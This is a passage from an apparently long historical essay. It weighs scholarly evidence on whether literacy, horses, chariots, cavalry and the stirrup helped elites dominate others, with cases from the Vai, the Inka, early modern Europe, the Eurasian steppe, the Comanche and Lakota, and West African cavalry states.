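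The psychological part of the theory is hard to test because most people learn to read at school, where they also learn to answer odd questions from strangers. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole avoided this problem by studying the Vai of Liberia (*The Psychology of Literacy*, 1981). In the 1830s a Vai man devised a script of roughly 200 signs, one for each syllable. Men learned it from friends or relatives rather than at school, and used it for letters and accounts. Other Vai learned Arabic by memorising the Qur'an, or English in government schools, and many could not read at all. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who were literate but unschooled with people who had been to school.

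Researchers gave several hundred adults tasks in sorting objects, remembering words and solving logical puzzles. The puzzles typically required people to reason from a premise they might know to be false. If literacy itself improved abstract thinking, people who could read Vai should have done better than people who could not read, but on most of these tasks they did not. English schooling did improve performance, especially how well people explained their answers, although the effect was weaker among those who had left school long before.

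Scribner and Cole did find narrower effects that matched what each group practised. Readers of Vai were better at understanding sentences broken into syllables. They also explained a board game more clearly to someone who could not see it, perhaps because letter-writers have to explain things to absent readers. People who had memorised the Qur'an were better at recalling a list that grew one word at a time.

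The study's results count against the idea that learning to read by itself makes a person a better reasoner, and against any claim that rulers who could read were mentally superior to subjects who could not. The scribes' advantage came from what courts, temples and tax offices allowed a literate person to do. But the study doesn't settle the historical question. The Vai had no libraries or written debates in their own script, so Goody could reply that literacy needs centuries of accumulated texts to have its full effect. People who chose to learn the script may also have differed from those who did not.

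### A commoner's hair in an Inka record

Ordinary people may sometimes have kept the same kinds of records as the state. The Inka recorded numbers on khipus, cords whose knots stood for units, tens and hundreds. Spanish chroniclers wrote that only high-ranking men made them. In *Stable isotope evidence for the participation of commoners in Inka khipu production*, Hyland, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on a khipu from about 1498 whose main cord is human hair 104 centimetres long. Hair normally takes more than eight years to grow to that length.

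Food leaves chemical traces in hair. Maize raises the proportion of a heavier form of carbon, and meat raises that of a heavier form of nitrogen. Both were low in this sample, and the sulphur showed no sign of seafood, so the person had eaten mostly tubers and greens, as commoners did. An official might conceivably have avoided meat, but he could hardly have avoided maize, because he had to drink maize beer at state ceremonies. Archaeologists first took a khipu specialist buried in a rich coastal grave for a male official, but have since identified her as a woman in her early twenties.

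The conclusion that a commoner made this khipu depends on the hair being the maker's. Hyland and colleagues argue that makers used hair as a signature, but most of their evidence comes from later centuries, when herders tied their own hair to khipus to take responsibility for the contents. On some khipus, however, hair in the hanging cords represented the people in the record. The evidence is also a single khipu, and nobody knows where in the Andes it came from. Even if a commoner did make it, keeping accounts did not mean ruling, since a villager could have recorded how much labour the community owed while officials decided the amount.

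### Printing and the slow spread of reading

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450, and printers had set up presses in more than 200 European cities by 1500. Book prices fell by roughly two thirds in those fifty years. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), Jeremiah Dittmar compared cities that adopted the press early with similar ones that did not. The two groups had grown at about the same pace before printing. Between 1500 and 1600, the population of the early adopters grew by about 21 percentage points more, while the average city grew by about 30%.

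Printers may have picked cities that already had good prospects, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. The first printers learned their trade there and tended to settle nearby. Cities closer to Mainz had not grown faster before 1450, and the link between presses and growth held up. This is good evidence that printing helped cities, unless closeness to Mainz brought some other benefit after 1500. City growth doesn't measure how widely people shared the gains, but Dittmar thinks much of the gain came from manuals on commercial arithmetic and bookkeeping, which would have helped merchants long before they helped labourers.

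Mass literacy came much later. Historians estimate literacy in England from the share of people who could sign their names, first on court records and oaths and later in marriage registers.

| Date | Men who could sign | Women who could sign |
|---|---|---|
| About 1500 | 10% | 1% |
| 1640s | 30% | 10% |
| 1750s | 60% | under 40% |
| 1841 | 67% | 51% |
| 1871 | 81% | 73% |
| 1900 | 97% | 97% |

The earliest row is little more than an informed guess. Signatures also miss people who could read but not write, many of them women, because schools taught writing after reading and often only to boys. Even so, almost four centuries after Gutenberg, about half of English brides could not sign the marriage register. China's history also suggests that printing alone was not enough to spread literacy widely. Chinese printers were producing books from carved wooden blocks by the ninth century, but most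 Chinese adults still could not read in the nineteenth.

Protestant churches gave many people a reason to learn to read. In 1524, Martin Luther urged German towns to found schools so that children could read Scripture. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann, in *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009), found that Prussian counties with more Protestants still had higher literacy in 1871, and that the pattern held when they used distance from Luther's Wittenberg to predict where Protestants lived. A Swedish church law of 1686 required everyone to learn to read, and clergy visited households to test people on the catechism. Like the founder of the Charles Town school, the Swedish clergy wanted believers who could read approved texts. By about 1800 nearly all Swedish adults could read print, though far fewer could write.

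Many people in power feared what the poor would read. When the British Parliament debated a bill to set up parish schools in 1807, the MP Davies Giddy warned that education would teach labourers to despise their lot and enable them to read seditious pamphlets. The House of Lords rejected the bill. Parliament also taxed newspapers at fourpence a copy, which made them too expensive for most workers, and in the early 1830s magistrates jailed hundreds of people for selling untaxed ones. Parliament cut the tax to a penny in 1836 and abolished it in 1855.

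When England made schooling compulsory in 1880, most adults could already sign their names, so the law extended literacy to the last groups without it rather than starting its rise. Lévi-Strauss saw compulsory education as an extension of state power, since a government whose subjects can all read can tell them that ignorance of the law is no excuse. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found some support for this view. In Europe and Latin America, governments mostly expanded primary schooling before their countries became democracies, and often after civil wars had frightened them. In Chile, the central government expanded schooling most in the provinces that had rebelled in 1859. Her evidence fits Lévi-Strauss's account of what rulers wanted from schools, but it doesn't show that pupils became more obedient.

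## Horses and military power in Eurasia

Tax records and schools gave rulers more control over their existing subjects, while horses helped some peoples take wealth from states hundreds of kilometres beyond their own pastures. That ability developed over at least 2,500 years, as people first kept horses, then rode them, then harnessed them to chariots, and finally fought on horseback in organised units.

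| Step | Approximate date | Military gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping horses | By 3500 BCE in Kazakhstan | None directly, since horses supplied meat and milk |
| Riding | Before 3000 BCE or about 2200 BCE (disputed) | Faster scouts, messengers and herders |
| Chariots | 2000–1800 BCE | A fast platform for a fighter on level ground |
| Cavalry | After about 1000 BCE | Large numbers of fighters who could strike and withdraw quickly |

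The dates for chariots and cavalry are fairly secure. Scholars disagree sharply about when people began to ride and how much difference it made.

### Whether the Yamnaya rode

The Yamnaya herded livestock on the grasslands north of the Black and Caspian Seas between about 3200 and 2600 BCE. Within one or two centuries, some of them moved as far west as Hungary, while a closely related group settled in the Altai Mountains, about 4,500 kilometres away. Their descendants supplied much of the ancestry of later Europeans. Many accounts attribute this expansion to horse riding, and some describe the migrants as mounted conquerors.

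*The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes* (Librado, Khan et al., 2021) rejects the explanation that steppe migrants rode into Europe on horseback. The study compared 273 ancient horse genomes and traced modern domestic horses to the steppes around the lower Volga and Don. Horses of this lineage began to spread across Eurasia only around 2200 to 2000 BCE, and within about a thousand years they had replaced almost every local population. People of the Corded Ware culture, in central and northern Europe, had at least two thirds steppe ancestry, but the four Corded Ware horses in the sample had almost none. If the migrants had arrived on horseback, these horses should have had more steppe ancestry.

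The same team's larger study of 475 ancient genomes, *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 BCE in Eurasia* (2024), found that the breeding population of the modern lineage was smallest from about 2700 BCE, then grew nearly fourteenfold in some thirty generations. For that growth to coincide with the Yamnaya expansion, horses would have needed about 27 years between generations, longer than they normally live. With a more realistic eight years, the growth dates to around 2200 BCE. At about that time, the average generation shortened from 7.4 years to 3.5, probably because breeders used younger animals to meet demand.

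Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd (2026), in *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding*, reply that people could have ridden long before one lineage became dominant. (Anthony also co-authored the 2021 study.) They note that Yamnaya horses were direct ancestors of the modern lineage and contributed about 95% of its ancestry. They also object that all four Corded Ware horses came from one ritual site in Bavaria, perhaps from a single event. When another team reanalysed the 2021 data, six of its ten best models gave these horses some steppe ancestry and four gave none. The 2024 study fitted new models and again found none, but it had no new Corded Ware horses, and four animals from one site are too few to settle what people rode across half a continent.

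The case for early riding also draws on human remains. Researchers found proteins from horse milk in the hardened dental plaque of two of 16 Yamnaya people from the Volga-Don steppes, while a separate study of four people from the North Caucasus found none. Wild mares are hard to milk, so this is good evidence that some Yamnaya people kept tame horses, but it doesn't show that they rode them.

Skeletons provide more direct evidence. In *First bioanthropological evidence for Yamnaya horsemanship* (2023), Trautmann, Frînculeasa and colleagues looked for six changes that years of riding can cause, including enlarged attachments for the thigh muscles, oval hip sockets, worn vertebrae and injuries from falls. They examined 217 skeletons, about 150 of them Yamnaya, and found five Yamnaya men with at least four of the six changes. One of them, from Strejnicu in Romania, had all six.

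Each skeletal change has other possible causes, so the diagnosis of riding depends on the combination. Critics have suggested wagon driving and habitual squatting as alternatives. Anthony and colleagues answer that no wagon model from the period has a raised seat, and that nearly all the Yamnaya skeletons show signs of squatting, though few have oval hip sockets. A more serious weakness, which Trautmann and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody has thoroughly compared known riders with known non-riders. Their method also identifies a rider in a Hungarian grave from about 4300 BCE, more than a thousand years before the Yamnaya, so either people were riding that early or the method sometimes produces false positives.

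The dental evidence comes from Botai, a settlement in northern Kazakhstan from about 3500 BCE. A bit can wear down the front edge of a horse's premolar. Anthony and Dorcas Brown found worn facets of at least three millimetres on five of 19 Botai teeth, and produced similar wear by riding horses with rope and other organic bits for 150 hours each. Other researchers doubt that bits caused the marks. According to *Early Pastoral Economies and Herding Transitions in Eastern Eurasia*, many theories about steppe migrations nevertheless rest on a chronology of riding that began with Botai. The horses' unusually short generations, inferred from their genomes, support the view that people there managed them, but Librado's 2024 study attributes the short generations to a need for meat. Botai horses also belonged to a different lineage, which survives as Przewalski's horse, so they are weak evidence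 about what the Yamnaya did.

The two sides agree more than it first appears. The 2024 study does not rule out small-scale riding before 2200 BCE, and Anthony and colleagues accept that riders had only a minor military role before about 1200 BCE. They cite a genetic study in which Liu and colleagues found that selection on a gene linked to fearfulness began around 3000 BCE, and that selection on both this gene and a second one, linked to back strength, intensified from about 2700 BCE. This would fit a history in which some Yamnaya herders rode, and riding became far more common as horses grew calmer and stronger.

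The Yamnaya migrations can be an example of horse-based domination only if the Yamnaya rode. Riding would have given them mobility and perhaps wealth, since a mounted herder in Mongolia can control three times as many sheep as one on foot, but neither amounts to mounted conquest. Anthony and colleagues think that horses may have served only as "taxis" whose riders dismounted to face danger, and Librado and colleagues suggest that Europe's population was already falling, which left room for newcomers. Human DNA can't settle whether the Yamnaya ruled the people already there, because it shows only who left descendants.

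### Chariots and the cost of fighting with horses

The earliest known spoke-wheeled chariots come from graves of the Sintashta culture, east of the Ural Mountains, around 2000 to 1800 BCE. Earlier wagons had solid wheels and usually moved at the pace of oxen. *From the Eurasian Steppes to the Roman Circuses* estimates that chariots raised travelling speed across the steppe from two to ten miles an hour. A driver could control the horses while a second man used a bow or spear, which made chariots useful in battle long before people fought effectively on horseback.

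The Sintashta people lived in fortified settlements and buried some of their dead with weapons, horses and chariots. Librado and colleagues suggest that drought had increased competition for pasture and strengthened hierarchy. Over the following centuries, people and horses from the west almost completely replaced earlier populations in the Central Asian steppes. This replacement is a better candidate for horse-based domination than the Yamnaya migrations, although archaeologists can't tell how much of it came from battles.

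In the Near East, chariots spread instead through specialist trainers and builders who travelled with the horse trade and whom existing rulers paid for their services. A Hittite text from about the fourteenth century BCE preserves instructions by a trainer named Kikkuli for feeding, exercising and resting chariot horses over more than six months. The Hebrew Bible gives the price of a chariot from Egypt as 600 shekels of silver and that of a horse as 150. A chariot with two horses would have cost 900 shekels, thirty times the compensation that biblical law set for an enslaved person killed by someone's ox. Scholars disagree about the dates of both passages, so the comparison is only rough.

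Few households could afford a chariot. In Syria and northern Mesopotamia, chariot warriors known as *maryannu* formed a privileged class, and some passed their rank to their sons. Palaces in Greece kept lists of chariots, wheels and armour, and issued equipment to fighters. Chariots thus strengthened the people who controlled palace stores and workshops, but they did not create this elite. Mesopotamia had kings and taxes for more than a thousand years before anyone there drove a chariot.

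### Mounted archers and the farming states

Armies adopted cavalry long after people learned to ride. Anthony and colleagues attribute the delay to weapons. Bronze Age long bows were awkward to use on horseback. A short, powerful bow made of several materials, with tips that curved away from the archer, appeared only around 1200 BCE. From about 1000 BCE, smiths also cast arrowheads of standard weight in large numbers. The historian Robert Drews emphasises the jointed bronze bit, which gave riders better control and appeared in the Caucasus at about the same time. Mounted archery probably needed the new bow, the standard arrowheads and the bit.

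In *Mapping the Spread of Mounted Warfare* (2016), Turchin, Currie and Turner date the beginning of mounted warfare to the tenth century BCE, the midpoint of its development between 1200 and 800. They count a society as having cavalry if at least 5% of its army rode, whether or not the riders dismounted to fight. Early evidence suggests the change was gradual. Assyrian carvings from the ninth century show horsemen working in pairs, one man shooting while the other holds the reins of both horses. At the battle of Qarqar in 853 BCE, a Syrian alliance reportedly fielded 2,000 cavalry, 4,000 chariots and 55,000 foot soldiers. The cavalry made up less than 4% of that force, below the study's threshold.

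By the eighth century BCE, horsemen were fighting across the whole Eurasian steppe. Cavalry favoured steppe peoples because they could keep large herds on open grass. Horses fed only on grass tire quickly under daily work, and nineteenth-century riders on the North American plains needed six to eight each. At that rate, 10,000 riders would need at least 60,000 horses. A herding society could supply them from its families' existing herds, and its boys grew up learning to ride and shoot.

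To have horses, farming states had to give up cropland for pasture, feed the animals grain, or buy them from abroad. Poor farmers could do none of this, so horses could be a mark of rank in farming societies even when they were fairly common property among neighbouring nomads. In Athens, the second-highest property class was called the *hippeis*, or horsemen, and in early Rome the cavalry came from wealthy families.

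The military advantage of horses could outweigh a huge difference in population. The Xiongnu, a nomadic confederation in Mongolia, probably numbered around a million people, while a Chinese census in 2 CE counted nearly 60 million. In 200 BCE, Xiongnu horsemen surrounded the first Han emperor at Baideng for seven days. China then agreed to send silk, grain, wine and an imperial bride in return for peace, and made payments under a series of treaties for more than sixty years.

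Nomads could extract so much because the Han state collected it for them. Raiders had to find each family's grain and carry it home, but a ruler who threatened the emperor could have tax officials gather the goods. In 89 BCE, long after the early treaties had broken down, the Xiongnu ruler demanded 10,000 bolts of silk and 5,000 *hu* of grain a year, as well as wine. That much grain, about 100,000 litres, would have fed only a few hundred people. The silk and wine were probably more important, because he could give them to chiefs whose loyalty he needed.

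The anthropologist Thomas Barfield argued in *The Perilous Frontier* (1989) that steppe empires depended on payments from China and therefore tended to rise alongside rich Chinese dynasties. The historian Nicola Di Cosmo disagrees, because archaeologists have found farms and workshops on the steppe. Payments to nomads were common, though. In the 440s, Attila the Hun forced the eastern Roman Empire to raise its annual payment from 700 to 2,100 pounds of gold. Under a treaty of 1005, China's Song dynasty sent the Liao, whose rulers came from the steppe, 200,000 bolts of silk and 100,000 ounces of silver a year, which Song officials considered cheaper than war.

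The Song emperors made payments but kept control of their own government, so payment did not always amount to domination. The Mongols took more control over the Russian principalities. After conquering them in the thirteenth century, the khans confirmed princes in office, counted households and demanded tribute and recruits. In the next century, the princes of Moscow won the right to collect the tribute from other Russian princes, which helped them dominate their rivals.

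Horses gave armies much less of an advantage where pasture was scarce or the ground was wet or thickly wooded. Turchin and colleagues note that elephants mattered more than horses in war in the jungles of India and South-East Asia. Even on open ground, disciplined foot soldiers could sometimes hold off cavalry.

### Cavalry and large states in the Seshat databank

Researchers can test whether cavalry had similar effects in many places by using Seshat, a databank that Peter Turchin helped to found, which records features of past societies in a standard form. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) used it to study 373 polities in 35 regions, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. For each century, the researchers recorded whether a society had each of 46 military technologies and combined the answers into one score.

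They then asked what predicted a higher score a century later. In simplified form, their model is

M(t) = a + bM(t − 1) + g₁X₁(t − 1) + g₂X₂(t − 1) + … + error

where M is the military score, t counts centuries, and each X is a possible cause. The coefficient g shows how much that cause adds once the society's earlier score is taken into account. Apart from the earlier score, the strongest predictor was a combined measure of iron and cavalry, with a standardised coefficient of 0.047. World population came next (0.039), followed by linguistic ties to well-armed societies (0.037), closeness to the Silk Routes (0.027) and farm yields (0.020). These effects are small over one century but can build up over many.

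The size of a polity and the sophistication of its government had no detectable effect on its military technology, which counts against the idea that large states simply developed better weapons. But the study doesn't show how military technology affected societies.

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 possible causes, in more than 100,000 combinations, against measures of a society's size, hierarchy and government. The best model combined farm productivity with military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE. UCLA Anderson Review reports that military technology and conflict had the strongest effect, that how long a society had farmed also mattered, and that the other hypotheses were not supported. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues,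 2020) had already linked large societies in Africa and Eurasia to early farming and closeness to the steppe.

Turchin claims in *The Pivot of History* that unprecedentedly large empires appear 300 to 400 years after cavalry reaches a region. He proposes that states in Iran and Mesopotamia adopted cavalry and conquered with it. In China and Rome, where horses were harder to obtain, he argues that states recruited enormous infantry armies to resist mounted enemies and had to grow large enough to support them. Regions far from the steppe, such as north-western Europe, faced less of this pressure and had no comparable empires before 1500.

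Turchin supports this claim with a table in his book *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025), but the length of the delay depends heavily on the date chosen for cavalry's arrival. Mounted archers had probably reached China's north-western border by the seventh or sixth century BCE, 300 to 400 years before the Qin dynasty unified the country in 221 BCE. But the state of Zhao adopted mounted archery only in 307 BCE, less than a century before unification.

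In some places, empires seem to have introduced cavalry, so those cases don't show that horses produced empires. According to the 2016 chronology, mounted warfare spread through most of India with the Mauryan Empire, and into southern China and northern Vietnam with Han conquests. A reader of Turchin's essay also pointed out that the empires of South America before 1492 had no horses. The Inka Empire shows that cavalry was not necessary for a large empire, though it could still have made one more likely.

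The statistical method rules out some mistakes by checking that one thing came before another, but a hidden cause can produce the same order. If a trade route brought horses to a region in one century and coins and professional officials in the next, cavalry would appear to predict government even if it had no effect. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also found iron and cavalry so closely correlated that they had to combine them, so it is hard to say how much horses contributed on their own.

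The meaning of the military score is also uncertain. Complexity Science Hub's *blossoms through time*, a guide to the 2022 data, describes military technology as a proxy for the intensity of conflict between societies. If so, the result may show that war encouraged larger states, whatever weapons people used.

Historians also object that the databank's research assistants sometimes coded disputed evidence as simply "present" or "absent" without enough help from specialists. In the best-known failure, a 2019 *Nature* paper by Whitehouse, Turchin and others used Seshat to argue that belief in moralising gods came after the rise of complex societies. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the analysis had treated missing evidence about such beliefs as evidence of their absence. Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted the paper in 2021.

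That error does not carry over to *Rise of the war machines*, which filled gaps in the predictors with statistical estimates but left gaps in the military score unfilled. But other errors in the data could affect many results at once, since six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity listed in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* use Seshat. *The two types of society* applied a different method to the databank and largely reproduced earlier findings about how societies group together, but its analysis could not reveal mistakes in the records or show that cavalry caused anything.

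Even if the results are right, they concern the size and organisation of states. Hierarchy is relevant to domination because more levels of officials usually mean that more people have to obey someone. But none of these measures shows how unequal household wealth was or how harshly an empire treated the people it ruled.

### The stirrup and feudalism

The historian Lynn White argued in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) that the stirrup produced feudalism, by which he meant a society where a class of mounted warriors held land in return for military service.

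White argued that a rider without stirrups risked falling off when he struck an enemy with a lance, so he relied on the strength of his arm. Stirrups let him hold the lance under his arm and strike with the combined weight of man and horse. He believed that Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks from 718 to 741, saw the value of this tactic and wanted more horsemen, but they were expensive. White estimated from prices in Frankish law that one man's equipment cost about as much as twenty oxen, or the plough teams of at least ten peasant families. In White's account, Martel therefore seized land from the Church and gave it to followers who agreed to fight on horseback.

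The argument depends on a chain of steps and fails if any of them is wrong. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked it in a 1963 review, and Bernard Bachrach examined the military evidence in 1970. Few Frankish graves from Martel's time contain stirrups. A chronicle describes his army at its most famous victory, near Poitiers in about 732, as standing firm like a wall, which suggests that the men fought on foot. Martel did take Church land, but he had other reasons to, since he needed to reward supporters and defeat rivals, and the sources don't link the seizures to a new way of fighting.

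The tactic seems to have become common more than three centuries later. On the Bayeux Tapestry, which depicts the Norman conquest of England in 1066, most horsemen throw their spears or stab overarm, and only a few hold them under the arm. Military historians have also argued that a high-backed saddle did more than stirrups to keep a rider in place when his lance struck.

Other societies adopted the stirrup without developing Frankish institutions as a result, which is further reason to doubt that it produced feudalism. Chinese riders used stirrups by the fourth century CE, and a Byzantine military manual from about 600 includes them in the equipment cavalrymen should have. Feudalism is also hard to define. Susan Reynolds argued in *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994) that the standard picture of it owes much to later lawyers, who imposed order on a wide variety of arrangements. If she is right, there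 may have been no single system in the eighth century for the stirrup to explain.

White's estimate of what a horseman cost has held up better, and it helps explain why mounted warriors, with or without stirrups, usually came from landowning families or depended on a lord. White also denied that technology determined history, and wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". He could therefore explain why the Anglo-Saxons, who had stirrups, continued to fight on foot. But if the result depended on whether a ruler chose to give land to horsemen, historians need something other than the stirrup to explain that choice.

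## Horses in the Americas and West Africa

The Americas offer something close to a comparison of societies with and without horses, which historians can't make for medieval Europe. Horses evolved in North America and, as far as anyone knows, died out there by the end of the last ice age. Spanish colonists brought domestic horses across the Atlantic after 1492. Within a few generations, many peoples of the Great Plains, whose only domestic animal had been the dog, were riding. This is a natural experiment because events outside the Plains brought the horses there, not any earlier growth in the size or warlikeness of Plains societies that made them want horses. There are also many cases to compare. *Bison Ecology and Bison Diplomacy* (Flores, 1991) counts almost three dozen groups that took up hunting bison on horseback between 1680 and 1880.

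Older accounts relied on colonial records and dated most of the spread of horses to after 1680, when the Pueblo people drove the Spanish out of New Mexico and took their herds. Taylor, Librado and colleagues (2023), in *Early dispersal of domestic horses into the Great Plains and northern Rockies*, combined radiocarbon dates, DNA and chemical traces from old horse remains. They found that horses had reached the central Plains and the northern Rocky Mountains by the first half of the seventeenth century, probably through exchange between Indigenous peoples. Three animals, from Wyoming, Kansas and New Mexico, clearly lived before 1680. The Wyoming horse was a foal that was born and died locally around 1650, in ancestral Comanche country, according to an article on Brewminate. In 1724 a European observer claimed that the Comanche could not yet raise colts.

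A few early horses don't show that many people rode. *The Rise and Fall of Plains Indian Horse Cultures* (Hämäläinen, 2003) retells the story of some Blackfoot bands who gathered around a dead horse on a hunting trip in about 1730. They had no word for it, so they named it the Big Dog. Horses may have been widespread but rare before 1680, and the Pueblo revolt that year could still have supplied them in large numbers.

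Guns, European traders and epidemics reached the Plains in the same centuries as horses, so a simple comparison of life before and after the horse cannot separate their effects. Comparing peoples who all had horses but lived in different climates is more informative, because long winters limited how many horses a people could keep.

### How the Comanche gained power

The Comanche moved to the southern Rocky Mountains in the late seventeenth century and learned mounted hunting from the Ute. By the 1710s they had enough horses to enter the southern Plains, where Apache communities hunted and farmed. Comanche herds needed the river valleys where the Apache had their gardens, because only the valleys had grass and water all year. The Apache also rode, but they had to stay near their crops and could not defend them against fast raids. By the early 1760s the Comanche had pushed almost all the Apache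 to the edges of the region.

According to Hämäläinen, a family needed about six horses to live as mounted nomads: one for hunting, two for riding, and three to carry the tent and belongings. In the early nineteenth century, an average family among the Comanche and their Kiowa allies had 35 horses and mules. These figures are approximate because they come from travellers' estimates, and where a traveller counted only people, Hämäläinen assumed ten to a household. Even so, the Comanche clearly kept far more animals than they needed for hunting.

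The Comanche traded their surplus animals, many of which they had taken in raids on Spanish and later Mexican ranches. Texas had wild horses, but ranch horses were already tame, and ranches also had mules, which sold for high prices. By about 1775 the Comanche had taken a large share of New Mexico's horses. They exchanged animals for guns, cloth, metal goods and corn, and some of their customers were New Mexicans replacing stolen stock. At one fair in 1847 they reportedly sold 1,500 mules to the Osage for goods worth $75,000.

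Raiders also took people. By the 1820s the Comanche and Kiowa held hundreds of captives from Texas and northern Mexico, who did much of the herding that the trade required. Horses made it easier to capture people, whose labor then allowed the raiders to keep more horses. The raids emptied roads and ranches across northern Mexico, and Hämäläinen argues that they unintentionally helped the United States conquer the region in the 1840s.

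The Comanche did this without forming an early state. They had band leaders and divisional headmen but no officials who taxed the population. Hämäläinen (2021), in *The Kinetic Empires of Native American Nomads*, treats the Comanche and the Lakota, farther north, as the most notable of several mounted powers in the grasslands of North and South America. If lasting extraction from weaker neighbours counts as domination, the Comanche dominated theirs for several generations.

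The Comanche's horse herds also helped destroy their food supply. Horses competed with bison for winter grazing along the rivers, and the Comanche let outsiders hunt on their land in return for trade. By the 1830s, few bison were left on the Texas Plains. With less food, the Comanche could not recover from epidemics, and their population fell from about 20,000 in the 1820s to under 5,000 in the 1860s. American hunters had killed nearly all the remaining bison by 1874, and the US Army defeated the Comanche the following winter.

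### Why results differed across the Plains

| People | Horses per household | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Comanche and Kiowa | About 35 | Dominated trade and raiding in the south until the bison declined |
| Lakota | About 20 | Conquered neighbours and defeated the US Army twice |
| Crow | 15–22 | Grew rich as traders, then lost herds to raiders |
| Piegan Blackfoot | About 10 | Hunted mainly on horseback |
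| Most other northern peoples | 1–5 | Still hunted largely on foot and fought over horses |
| Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara | 1–2 | Farmed and traded, but suffered sieges and epidemics |

Hämäläinen's figures show that more horses did not simply mean more power. On the northern Plains, cold and hunger killed many animals every winter. In 1801–02 the Gros Ventre lost between 80 and 100 horses to the cold and more than 100 to raiders, leaving them with almost none. Peoples who could not breed enough horses had to buy or steal them, and they raided one another for more than half a century.

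The Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara lived in farming villages on the Missouri River. They sold most of the horses they acquired, partly because large herds would have competed with their cornfields. Their harvests stayed good, but mounted Lakota besieged the villages and forced people to pay tribute in corn. The crowded villages also suffered more from disease. In 1837–38, smallpox killed about a third of the Hidatsa, half the Arikara and nearly all the Mandan, so it is impossible to say how much of their decline Lakota cavalry caused.

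The Lakota had few horses until the 1780s and could not get past these villages. They then acquired enough to fight on horseback, around the time smallpox was weakening the villagers. By 1850 the Lakota controlled a vast area between the Platte and upper Missouri rivers. In the 1820s both the Lakota and the Comanche numbered more than 20,000. By the early 1870s fewer than 4,000 Comanche remained, while 11,000 Lakota still lived independently of government agencies.

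Hämäläinen credits the Lakota's moderate herds for much of this difference. Twenty horses per household were enough for hunting and war but too few to ruin the grazing for bison. This is plausible, but the Lakota also had weak neighbours and reliable access to American traders, and escaped some of the epidemics that spread along the southern trails. With only one clear success to study, historians can't tell how much herd size mattered.

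### Rich and poor families, and women's work

Horses also divided people within each society. Among the Kiowa and Comanche, a few men owned dozens or even hundreds of surplus horses, middling families had ten to twenty, and poor men had few or none. The poor borrowed horses to hunt and looked after the owners' herds in return. They struggled to marry, because a man without horses had little to offer a bride's family.

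The divisions seem to have been more rigid in the north, where horses were scarcer. Suppose a poor family owns a third of the average number of horses. Where the average is 36, it has 12, twice what it needs to live as mounted nomads. Where the average is six, it has two, so its members have to walk when the camp moves and may depend on someone else for a hunting horse. The Gini coefficient could be the same in both places, but the poor family in the north would be much easier to exploit.

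The ethnologist John Ewers interviewed elderly Blackfoot people in the 1940s for *The Horse in Blackfoot Indian Culture* (1955), one of the main sources on this inequality. Hämäläinen reports that rich Blackfoot men lent horses to poor hunters and took between half and all of the bison robes as payment. The lenders sold the robes at trading posts, and some did more than $2,000 of trade a year. They gave away food and goods generously but seldom gave horses to anyone outside their close family. The Blackfoot called the sons of the very rich *minipoka*, or children of plenty.

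Families could pass down such fortunes but could also lose them quickly. Ewers recorded a tradition that the chief Buffalo Back Fat warned his family not to put all their wealth into horses, because an enemy could take them all in a single night. He advised them to store clothing, weapons and sacred bundles that they could exchange for new horses, a reserve that poor families did not have.

The market for robes made the inequality worse. American traders wanted large numbers of them after 1830, and women did the slow work of scraping and tanning the hides. Men paid for each marriage with horses, so a man with many horses could marry more wives and sell more of the robes they made. Hämäläinen thinks that horses began the division into ranks and that the fur trade accelerated it, but both arrived on the northern Plains within a few decades of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

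In horse-rich societies, women no longer had to carry the family's belongings between camps, but they took on new work, including gathering cottonwood bark to feed horses in winter. Their workload depended on rank. The chief wife of a rich Comanche man might direct several junior wives and captives, while women in middling families did more of the herding themselves. The Blackfoot used a term meaning "slave wife" for any wife after a man's third. Many of these women married very young, owned little and suffered beatings. Hämäläinen warns that the white men who wrote about Plains women often misjudged them, but he considers the abuse of additional wives well established.

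### Cavalry states of the West African savanna

Horses reached West Africa long before Europeans arrived by sea. Mounted warriors there often governed farming populations directly, so the region is a better test than the Plains of whether horses helped build states. The two standard works are Robin Law's *The Horse in West African History* (1980) and Jack Goody's *Technology, Tradition, and the State in Africa* (1971).

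*The Horse, Battles, and the State* (Kumagai 2022) cites Law for the view that invading horsemen founded many West African states, from Ghana in the first millennium CE to Gonja in the sixteenth century. The early cases are doubtful. The geographer al-Bakri wrote in 1068 that the king of Ghana could raise 200,000 men, including more than 40,000 archers, but that the country's horses were very small. Ghana was therefore powerful before it had strong cavalry. Law places the spread of larger horses, saddles and stirrups mainly in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, when Mali reportedly had 10,000 horsemen in an army of 100,000. Stories of conquering founders also come largely from the traditions of ruling families, who had reason to present themselves as heirs of conquerors.

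Many of the best horses came across the Sahara or by sea, and rulers paid for them with captives. In 1455 the Venetian trader Alvise da Cadamosto sold seven horses to a Wolof ruler in present-day Senegal for a promised 100 slaves. Early in the next century, the traveller Leo Africanus wrote that the king of Bornu, near Lake Chad, gave 15 or 20 slaves for a horse. Merchants sometimes waited months for payment while the king raided for slaves.

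These prices pushed rulers into continual slave raids. Suppose a king keeps 1,000 imported horses, each lives five years in his service, and a horse costs ten captives. He has to replace 200 horses a year, which takes 2,000 captives. If disease halves the horses' years of service, he needs 4,000 captives a year. Local breeding reduced the need for imports, but rulers prized the larger foreign horses, which often died young.

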